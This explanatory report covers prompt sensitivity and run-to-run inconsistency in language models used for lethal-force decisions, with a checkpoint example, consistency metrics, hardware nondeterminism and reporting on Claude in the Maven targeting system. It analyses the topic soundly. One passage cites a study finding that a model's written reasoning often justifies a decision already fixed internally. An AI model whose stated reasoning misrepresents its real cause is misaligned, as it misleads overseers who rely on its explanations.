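# Prompt sensitivity and run-to-run inconsistency of language models in high-stakes judgments

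## How a language model reaches a decision, and why variation matters for the use of force

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. Given the facts of a case and a list of options, it will pick one, but its choice may change when the user rewords the question, reorders the options or adds a sentence that contains no new fact. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. The choice may also change when the user runs the identical request again, which researchers call run-to-run variation.

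Variation in a language model's answers is harmless in most uses and welcome in some kinds of writing. It is harder to accept in medicine or law, and hardest when the answer could affect whether someone is killed. Armed forces already use language models to help plan strikes, and one argument against letting the models make lethal decisions is based on this inconsistency.

### From a prompt to an answer

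In an invented case, a pickup truck with two people in it drives towards a military checkpoint at dusk. It is 150 metres away and moving at 40 kilometres an hour, so it will reach the barrier in a little over 13 seconds. Soldiers have flashed a light, but the driver has not slowed. Two days earlier a car bomb went off at another checkpoint on the same road. A language model must answer "engage" (open fire), "hold" (do not fire, keep watching) or "refer to a human".

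The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, and it usually holds more than the facts of the case. Whoever builds the system writes instructions that stay the same from case to case, which engineers call the system prompt. Here they might set out the rules for opening fire and require the model to reply with one option only. The prompt also includes the facts, in someone's words, and the options, listed in some order. One case can therefore produce many different prompts, partly because a tired soldier typing a report will word it differently from a test engineer.

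Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights, the billions of values set during training, and calculates a score for every possible next token. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

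Suppose for simplicity that each option is a single token, and that the model gives "hold" a probability of 0.90, "refer" 0.07 and "engage" 0.03. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.90 produces "hold", one from 0.90 up to 0.97 produces "refer", and the rest produce "engage". If the number is 0.41 on one run and 0.98 on the next, the model answers "hold" and then "engage", even though its weights, its probabilities and the truck it is assessing are the same in both runs.

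A probability of 0.90 sounds high, but it leaves plenty of room. Two runs of this prompt will disagree about 18% of the time. Ten runs will all come out "hold" only about 35% of the time. Over a thousand identical trucks, the model will answer "engage" about thirty times. (The 0.90 is also not a 90% chance that holding fire is right. It is the chance that the model writes "hold", which is a fact about the model and only indirectly about the truck.)

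Operators can adjust how much the draw matters through a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores, so the favourite wins more often; a high one flattens them. For the checkpoint prompt, with the figures above taken as the values at a temperature of 1, the formula gives:

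| Temperature | "hold" | "refer" | "engage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 68.4% | 19.1% | 12.5% |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so the software instead takes the most likely token every time. This removes nearly all the randomness of the draw, though small differences in the arithmetic can still occur on real hardware. It also hides how close a decision was. A model that gave "hold" a probability of 0.51 and "engage" 0.49 would output "hold" on every run. A slightly different wording, such as "closing on the checkpoint" instead of "approaching the checkpoint", might reverse those probabilities, and the model would then output "engage" on every run.

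Many current models also write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, and this changes where the variation comes from. Each word of the reasoning is itself a draw, and each becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. If $r$ stands for a possible passage of reasoning, then

$$P(\text{engage}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{engage} \mid r)$$

Suppose that in 3% of runs the model begins, early in its reasoning, to interpret the missed light signal as a sign of hostile intent. By the end of that reasoning, "engage" may be almost certain, while in most other runs "hold" is almost certain. The overall split is still roughly 90, 7 and 3, but anyone who looked at a single run would see a confident answer with reasons and could not tell whether the run was common or rare.

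### Advice and firing

The effect of a stray "engage" depends on what the model is connected to. In a decision-support system, the software informs or recommends and a person decides, so an officer who sees the word on a screen may look at the truck and overrule it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the same output would cause the weapon to fire.

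The same model could be used in both arrangements. In the first, the model's advice varies, and the harm depends on how well the officer catches bad advice. This is harder because the screen normally shows only one answer, without the others the model might have given.

### Language models in military use in 2026

The best-documented military use of a language model is inside the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite imagery and other intelligence. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which are not language models, put a yellow box around possible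 targets. A user can select one, compare nearby strike assets and order the strike without leaving the platform.

Language models came later and do different work. They answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. In a Palantir demonstration reported by NDTV, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst then questions a chatbot. Each typed question, together with any instructions and intelligence the platform adds, is a prompt in the sense above.

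The language model in Maven at the start of 2026 was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. It relies on a Washington Post report that cites three people familiar with the system, according to the extract carried by OODA Loop. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a combined system that lets commanders generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance.

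CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* gives a more modest account. A source who knew Claude's military capabilities told the network that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, that humans still drove the targeting process, and that the terms of use required humans to make any decision on targets. These accounts are probably closer than they look, because a summary that puts one site ahead of another is already a kind of ranking. But it is still not publicly clear how much of any target list came from the language model and how much from Maven's other software. It also follows that experiments in which a model picks "engage" or "hold" are a simplified stand-in for the work language models are known to do in Maven, where variation would more often show up as a different summary or order of priorities.

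The scale is better established. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives official figures of 13,000 targets in 38 days and, at one point, about 20 billion tokens a day passing through Maven. None of these accounts describes a language model releasing a weapon.

Claude has since left the platform. Anthropic insisted on terms that ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and designated the company a supply chain risk. Courts have split over the designation; *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a ruling in the Pentagon's favor. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that all the Maven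 work had moved to other models months before. Michael also described Maven users comparing newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT with xAI's Grok.

The swap matters for consistency because each model has its own weights and therefore its own probabilities for the possible answers about the truck at the checkpoint. Testers can infer little about Grok from how often Claude answers "hold". The turnover is also deliberate policy. Kane and Chaudhry note that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release.

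The campaign's most notorious strike is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Breaking Defense reports at least 175 dead. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, consider it increasingly certain that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. Other reporting does not confirm this. Klare calls the role of AI unclear and cites a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use and that the site went onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. CBS News could not verify that Claude played any part, and by late November the Pentagon had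 still not released its findings. In any case, an error caused by an out-of-date map is not evidence of inconsistency, because a perfectly consistent model would have made the same mistake on every run.

### The argument from inconsistency

People object to machines that kill on several grounds, including dignity and accountability for mistakes. The argument from inconsistency is narrower. It has three premises, and critics have given an obvious reply to each.

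1. Language models give different decisions on the same case. The main objection is that the changes cluster in close calls and contrived test prompts, so that clear cases would come out the same way nearly every time.
2. Those who approve weapons or delegate force must be able to foresee the decisions that will follow. The main objection is that commanders already delegate force to soldiers, whose decisions also vary, so the standard cannot be as strict as the argument needs.
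3. The variation in language models is too large to meet that standard, and nobody can bound it well enough. The main objection is that engineers can shrink it, for instance by setting the temperature to zero, fixing the wording of prompts, or running each case many times and sending any split to a human.

Therefore commanders should not delegate lethal decisions to these models.

Experiments can settle the claim that models vary, and much of it is already beyond dispute because sampling produces variation by design. How much they vary, and on which cases, is still open. The requirement of foresight is a claim about law and command, so its support has to come from documents such as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty provision that obliges states to examine new weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The third premise, that the variation is too large, needs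 both kinds of support because it depends on a measurement and a standard to compare it with. Few people would accept the model at the checkpoint if it answered "engage" in 3% of runs. If careful engineering reduced that to one run in a million, across every wording a soldier might plausibly use, the argument would be seriously weakened. The argument also does not concern how often the models are right, since a model that answered "engage" to every vehicle on every run would pass any test of consistency.

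The conclusion does not apply to the computer-vision models that draw Maven's yellow boxes. It also concerns delegation, and on paper no decision is delegated to a decision-support system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference covered by Breaking Defense that humans and machines each make mistakes alone, and that he wants a team in which a human always analyses the situation. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review a target. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Küsters and Conradie argue that the United States and Israel keep a human in the loop in name only, partly because of automation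 bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

In the checkpoint example, the model answers "engage" for about thirty of a thousand trucks. If holding fire was right each time and the officers on duty reject nine of every ten of these recommendations, about three trucks come under fire. If the officers have 13 seconds to decide and approve every recommendation, all thirty come under fire, as many as if the model controlled the gun directly.

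## Consistency, accuracy, reliability and predictability told apart

People who argue about military AI often use "inconsistent", "unreliable" and "unpredictable" almost interchangeably. Anyone making the argument from inconsistency has to distinguish them, because the evidence is about how often models change their answers, while the standards they appeal to are mostly about whether a system works and whether people can foresee what it will do.

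### Four properties

Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same decision on the same case, whether the operator repeats the prompt exactly or rewords it. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, so measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. Reliability is how often a system does what its users need under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in a given situation, including an untested one. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, similarly treats reliability as a measure of how often a system fails and predictability as a matter of how it will perform in a particular circumstance.

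None of these properties guarantees the next. Suppose a model at the checkpoint answers "engage" for every truck that tows a trailer, on every run and in every wording. It is consistent, but wrong about every farmer towing one. Another model decides correctly on 95% of a thousand typed test reports, but on only 70% of the reports that soldiers send at night, with missing words and wrong grid references. The 95% is an accurate score for the test reports, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is at the checkpoint. A better model might decide correctly on 99 of every 100 real reports, which would make it reliable for many purposes. But if no one can find a pattern in its errors, they aren't predictable, and an officer looking at a particular truck can't tell whether the model is wrong about it.

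Average accuracy can also hide instability. Suppose two models are each right on 90 cases in 100, but one gets the same ten cases wrong on every run, while the other gets a different ten wrong each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and prefer the model with fixed errors, because engineers can find them and guard against them. That preference seems right for most purposes but not all, since a majority vote over several runs would remove most of the erratic model's mistakes and none of the other's.

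A system can be predictable without being right. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how far one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and their definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes. A turret that fires at everything in range, for example, is highly predictable even when it fires at the wrong targets.

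Good performance may not earn users' trust. *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's report on a 2025 conference held by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a conflict-forecasting system that made measurably accurate predictions but that its intended users still did not trust. Its developers concluded that the users were right not to trust it, because they could not see how it worked or know how it might fail.

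### Deterministic but unpredictable

A deterministic program produces the same output whenever it receives the same input. A language model at a temperature of zero comes close to this, but that does not make its behaviour predictable, because predicting its behaviour includes predicting how it will respond to prompts that nobody has written yet.

Suppose a model answers "hold" on every run when a report reads "the truck has not slowed, despite the signal", but answers "engage" on every run when the comma is removed. A test engineer who ran only the version with the comma, even a million times, would record perfect consistency and wrongly expect "hold" for the other version. Someone with a copy of the model could predict the answer by running the exact prompt in advance, but the prompt doesn't exist until about 13 seconds before the truck reaches the barrier, so the commander who deployed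 the system there weeks earlier could not have run it.

When a model's answers vary randomly, their totals can still be predictable. If the model answers "engage" on 3% of runs, a commander can foresee that it will give that answer for about 30 of a thousand identical trucks, and usually for between 20 and 40, but nobody can foresee which ones. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the standard concerns totals or the individual truck at the barrier. The ICRC's phrase "a particular circumstance" suggests that it concerns the individual truck.

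The ICRC report also distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. People know that an old-fashioned landmine explodes under enough weight, but not who will step on it. All autonomous weapons share this uncertainty about outcomes, because events around them trigger them. Machine learning adds uncertainty about the process. Restricting a weapon's task, area and operating time makes the consequences easier to foresee, which is one reason to judge a language model together with the limits on its use.

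UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, noted continuing ambiguity about what it means for an intelligent system to be "predictable". Summarizing that study in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) report that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. How well operators can anticipate a system depends partly on their understanding of it and partly on the environment. For example, an engineer who has watched a model handle ten thousand reports may foresee its answers on a quiet road better than a newly arrived lieutenant can in a crowded city.

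### When two prompts put the same case

Anyone who counts inconsistent answers assumes that the case stayed the same while the prompt changed. Rabanser and colleagues treat the case as unchanged if the prompt keeps its meaning. Paraphrases, reordered data fields and changed date formats should therefore not affect the answer, and "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" count as the same request.

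That works well for customer service, but it is too narrow for decisions about force. The sentence "many people are relying on your judgment" changes the meaning of the prompt but adds no information about the truck. A more useful test is to imagine that the two prompts led to different decisions, and that an officer had to justify this to an investigator by citing only what differs between the prompts. If that would be a valid reason under the rules that govern the decision (the law, the rules of engagement, the orders for the checkpoint), the prompts describe different cases; otherwise they describe the same case. Testers should sort the prompts this way before they see any answers, or they will be tempted to explain away every inconvenient change in the answer by calling it a new case.

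| Change to the checkpoint prompt | Would the rules accept it as a reason? | Same case? |
|---|---|---|
| "Engage" moves from first to last in the list of options | No | Yes |
| "18:40" becomes "6.40 pm" | No | Yes |
| "3 in 10 such trucks carried bombs" becomes "7 in 10 did not" | No, the figures are equivalent | Yes |
| "Many people are relying on your judgment" | No, it states nothing about the truck | Yes |
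| Two children are visible in the truck | Yes | No |
| "This is a training exercise" | Yes, nobody would come under fire | No |

Harder examples depend on what a reader would infer. "The driver has not slowed" and "the driver ignored the signal" look like paraphrases, but "ignored" implies that the driver saw the signal. An officer could cite that as a sign of hostile intent, so a model that responds to the difference may be reading carefully. The colour of the truck is normally irrelevant, and if changing it from white to blue changed the model's answer, that would count against the model. But if an intelligence report has warned of a white truck, the same change is a good reason to decide differently.

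People disagree about whether a model's advice should depend on which state it is advising. Suppose one prompt about a naval incident asks for advice to the United States and another asks for advice to China. On one view, the state's name should not matter, because a rule that binds both states forbids the same strike by either. On the other view, it clearly matters, because the two states have different treaty commitments, allies and forces, so sound advice to one could be foolish for the other.

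Both views can be right because they apply to different questions. The state's name is irrelevant to whether a strike would break a rule that binds both states, but relevant to what the state should do. Experimenters can narrow the dispute by specifying the same alliances, forces and obligations in both prompts. A large gap that remains is harder to justify, although naming a real state always introduces some of its history.

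### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases on which the decision changes between two runs or two versions of the prompt. If $y_{i1}$ and $y_{i2}$ are the two decisions on case $i$, and there are $N$ cases, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } y_{i1} \neq y_{i2}}{N}$$

Researchers also report all-runs agreement, the share of cases on which every one of $K$ runs gives the same decision. For a model that gives one of two answers with probability $p$, independently on each run, the expected value is

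$$A_K = p^K + (1-p)^K$$

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability $p = 0.9$ on each run, two runs agree 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, so the flip rate is 18%. Five runs all agree only about 59% of the time. A difference between 82% agreement in one experiment and 59% in another may therefore come entirely from the number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. A success rate of 0.9 gives a score of 0.64. The score rescales two-run agreement, which is 0.82 in this case, so that a coin toss gets 0 and perfect repetition gets 1 (2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64). With only five runs per task, the estimate would average about 0.71, because small samples understate variation. All of these measures need answers from a fixed list. Experimenters who study free-text advice have to score how similar two passages are,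 with tools such as BERTScore.

A flip rate takes no account of how much agreement would arise by chance. Krippendorff's alpha tries to correct for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the same answers fell on the cases at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. With two runs and two possible answers, $D_o$ is the flip rate, and

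$$D_e = \frac{2\,n_e\,n_h}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n_e$ and $n_h$ count the "engage" and "hold" answers over both runs, and $n$ is their total. The table applies this to two invented sets of ten trucks.

| | Mixed trucks | Mostly harmless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs "hold" | 4 | 8 |
| Both runs "engage" | 4 | 0 |
| Runs differ | 2 | 2 |
| Flip rate ($D_o$) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Engage" answers out of 20 | 10 | 2 |
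| Expected disagreement ($D_e$) | 0.526 | 0.189 |
| Alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

The model changes its answer on two trucks in each set, yet alpha falls from respectable to worse than chance. When nearly all the answers are "hold", chance alone would produce very little disagreement, so two changed answers can exceed it. A set of harmless trucks also can't test whether the model recognises a dangerous one.

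The same thing happens with real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa, a close relative of alpha, was 0.411 for that question, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.846. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale despite exact agreement of 78.6%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa.

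Raw agreement has the opposite weakness, since it can be high even when two passes agree on almost none of the rare cases. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols in which about 200 mark the renaming of a gene. If two annotators marked entirely different sets of 200, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Similarly, if the model assesses all thousand identical trucks twice, the two passes will agree on about 94% of them. But of the thirty or so trucks marked "engage" on the first pass, only about one will be marked "engage" again on the second. Alpha would be close to zero, which is informative here because only chance separates those trucks from the rest.

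Neither the flip rate nor alpha is enough alone for decisions about force. The most useful figure to add is probably how often a second run repeats an "engage" from the first, which is 3% for these trucks.

### Splitting the variation into its parts

Some variation is desirable, since a model ought to answer differently about a family and a car bomb. Let $Y$ be 1 for "engage" and 0 for "hold", let $p_{cw}$ be the probability of "engage" on case $c$ in wording $w$, and let $\bar p_c$ be the average of that probability over wordings. The total variance then splits exactly:

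$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_c(\bar p_c) + E_c\left[\operatorname{Var}_w(p_{cw})\right] + E_{c,w}\left[p_{cw}(1-p_{cw})\right]$$

The terms on the right are the variation from differences between cases, from wording and from sampling. Suppose two kinds of vehicle are equally common, and soldiers use two wordings equally often:

| Probability of "engage" | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
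|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Car bomb | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The total variance is 0.25. Differences between the vehicles account for 0.16 of it, wording for 0.01 and sampling for 0.08. So 64% of the variation reflects the cases, and the rest is inconsistency. (A high share for the cases is no proof of accuracy. A model that fired on families and waved car bombs through would score just as well.)

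Alpha is closely related to this split. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a statistics package, shows that one form of the coefficient arises from a model that separates variation between cases from variation within them. In this example, alpha would be about 0.64 if testers mixed the two wordings and about 0.36 if they used only wording B. It would be 1 if they used only wording A, so a laboratory that tested only that wording would report a perfectly consistent model.

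The split also shows that a temperature of zero can hide inconsistency. In the earlier close call, a change of wording moves the probability of "engage" from 0.49 to 0.51. With ordinary sampling, nearly all of the variance of 0.25 comes from the random draw. At temperature zero, the variance is still 0.25, but all of it comes from the wording, so a tester who only repeats identical prompts will find none.

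### Reliability research on AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues start from engineers' much older definition of reliability, the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a set time under specified conditions. This definition requires an agreed idea of failure, a known mix of demands, and fixed limits on operating conditions. They argue that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, currently lack all three. For example, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or meet a web page that no designer anticipated. A checkpoint with three permitted answers is easier to specify than the open internet, but the mix of vehicles and reports would still change as the war changed.

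They therefore measure several properties separately. Consistency covers repeated runs under the same conditions; robustness covers reworded instructions, altered data formats and failing tools; and safety covers broken rules and the resulting harm. They use "predictability" differently from how it is used in military debates, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. One part of this is calibration, on which an agent does well if it is right on 70% of the tasks to which it assigns 70% confidence. But if it assigns 70% to every task, a user can't use the figure to choose which answers to refer to a human. A user also can't tell from confidence of any kind what the agent will do on a task it has not yet seen.

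Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Most handled simulated tool failures and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to paraphrase varied substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more.

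These scores can miss changed decisions. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. A model that got five of ten cases right in the original wording, and only the other five right after paraphrase, would score a perfect 1 despite a flip rate of 100%. Outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeded, so if "hold" was correct, a model that answered "engage" on one run and "refer" on the next would count as consistent because both answers were wrong. None of the tasks involved the use of force, so the results are better evidence that consistency and accuracy can diverge than of how often a model would change its answer at a checkpoint.

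Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more autonomy a system has, the more reliable it should be, which also applies to weapons. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

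## Why an identical prompt can produce different decisions

Identical prompts sometimes produce different answers even when operators turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero. This happens because computers round numbers, hardware differs, and providers change their systems without telling customers.

### The random draw

How much a lower temperature helps depends on how close the decision is. The table compares the checkpoint prompt with the earlier close call, where the model gives "hold" a probability of 51% and "engage" 49% at a temperature of 1.

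| Temperature | Checkpoint prompt: "hold" | Two runs disagree | Close call: "hold" | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 1.4% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 18% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 68% | 48% | 50.5% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 removes almost all the disagreement between runs on the checkpoint prompt but hardly any on the close call. Only a temperature of exactly zero makes every run give the same decision on the close call.

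Some models don't offer the setting. OpenAI's GPT-5 didn't, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) measured the model's variation by running it three times on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

### How one word redirects a long answer

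A model that writes out its reasoning may sample thousands of tokens before it answers, and an early one can settle the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such tokens in GPT-3.5. They went through an answer token by token, substituted other likely tokens, and had the model finish the text many times from each. In their illustration, a model that must name the British head of state first writes down the current year. It then names Queen Elizabeth if it wrote "2021" and King Charles if it wrote "2024". In GPT-3.5's answers, the token that changed the outcome was sometimes a punctuation mark, or "that" instead of "who".

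GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but newer models also choose each word based on the words before it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to the first few tokens could switch a reasoning model between working straight through a problem and going back to check its steps, with large effects on its performance. Because small differences can redirect a model's reasoning in this way, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) treats a passage of reasoning as one sample from many possible ones, and reruns the model from intermediate points to find out which sentences matter.

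Some decisions seem to form before the model writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a software tool, sometimes before it had produced any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. The study did not test decisions about force, but if they work the same way, random draws in the reasoning would matter less than they seem to, and the reasoning would be a poor guide to their cause.

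### Rounding, and other people's requests

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the model's token scores can still change between runs. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can reach different decisions from the same numbers if it adds them in a different order. Suppose the score for "engage" is 1.01, and the score for "hold" is the sum of 1.00 and five contributions of 0.004. If the computer starts at 1.00 and adds the contributions one at a time, it rounds each result of 1.004 back to 1.00, and "engage" wins by 1.01 to 1.00. If it adds the five contributions together first, it gets 0.020 and then a total of 1.02, so "hold" wins. Real chips usually carry extra digits while they add, but many models store their results in bfloat16, a format that keeps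 only two to three significant decimal digits.

A fixed order of addition would give the same total every time, so something must change the order between runs. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that it was mostly wrong to blame the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts finish, a common explanation until then. Its researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

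Most of the variation between runs of an identical prompt has been traced to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. The arithmetic for a user's request can therefore change with the number of other people sending prompts at the same moment, even though their text stays separate from the request. The user can't control that number.

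To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs would have matched word for word less than 8% of the time. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

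Queens is in New York City, so the texts that diverged there did not contradict each other on that fact. A count of distinct texts therefore overstates how often a decision would change. The remaining problem may be small for short answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, argues that at a temperature of zero, answers vary only on the few items where two options are nearly tied.

Rounding is more likely to change at least one token when a model reasons at length. If rounding could change one token in a thousand, a one-token answer would be at risk 0.1% of the time, but a 2,000-token passage of reasoning would have an 86% chance of containing at least one such token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, observed the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them under a realistic load. The two versions of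 an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much hardware and batch size affect accuracy. They ran four small models at temperature zero in twelve settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of two models that did not write long reasoning varied by only about 2 points. On a larger test, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point. That fell to 2.2% with FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits.

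Nine points on a 30-problem test is fewer than three problems. In one example of a divergence, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting. Under another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Rounding had moved the probability of "know" by about three percentage points, which is enough to reverse the checkpoint model's answer in a 51–49 case.

### Different chips and different experts

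Some of the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured came from the hardware. Using four GPUs tended to produce more variation than using two, and one type of chip produced slightly more than the other. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) identifies updates to drivers and software libraries as another source. A provider may also send two identical requests to different machines.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which can magnify these differences. A component called a router scores the model's many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only the few that score highest. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, which may change the result far more than the rounding error alone would.

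Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same text through the same model in two programs, one for generating answers and one for training. The routers made different choices about 10% of the time, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Two runs of one program should differ less than that. Routing adds no randomness of its own. Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave identical outputs on every run once Thinking Machines Lab had fixed the order of the additions.

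### When the provider changes the model

The system behind a provider's model may change from one day to the next. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities of the first token in each reply and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay fixed. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. Two providers declined to give details, and two others did not reply. The method can't show whether a provider replaced the model or only altered the software or hardware around it.

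A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used near-ties to detect changes to models, because the replies to prompts that produce near-ties shift after even a tiny change. The researchers tried up to 2,000 meaningless one-token prompts per endpoint, looking for any that produced more than one first word at a temperature of zero. They found at least one on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. This shows that near-ties can be found on many endpoints, but not that they are common in real cases. In 23 days of monitoring, eight of 53 endpoints changed. One of these changes occurred because the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, according to its public changelog.

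A model's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool, Claude Code. In April it added a standing instruction to be less wordy, which it withdrew four days later because the quality of the code had suffered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights were unaffected. The new instruction technically changed the prompt, but users who typed the same request as before couldn't see that. Anthropic reported that at first it had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

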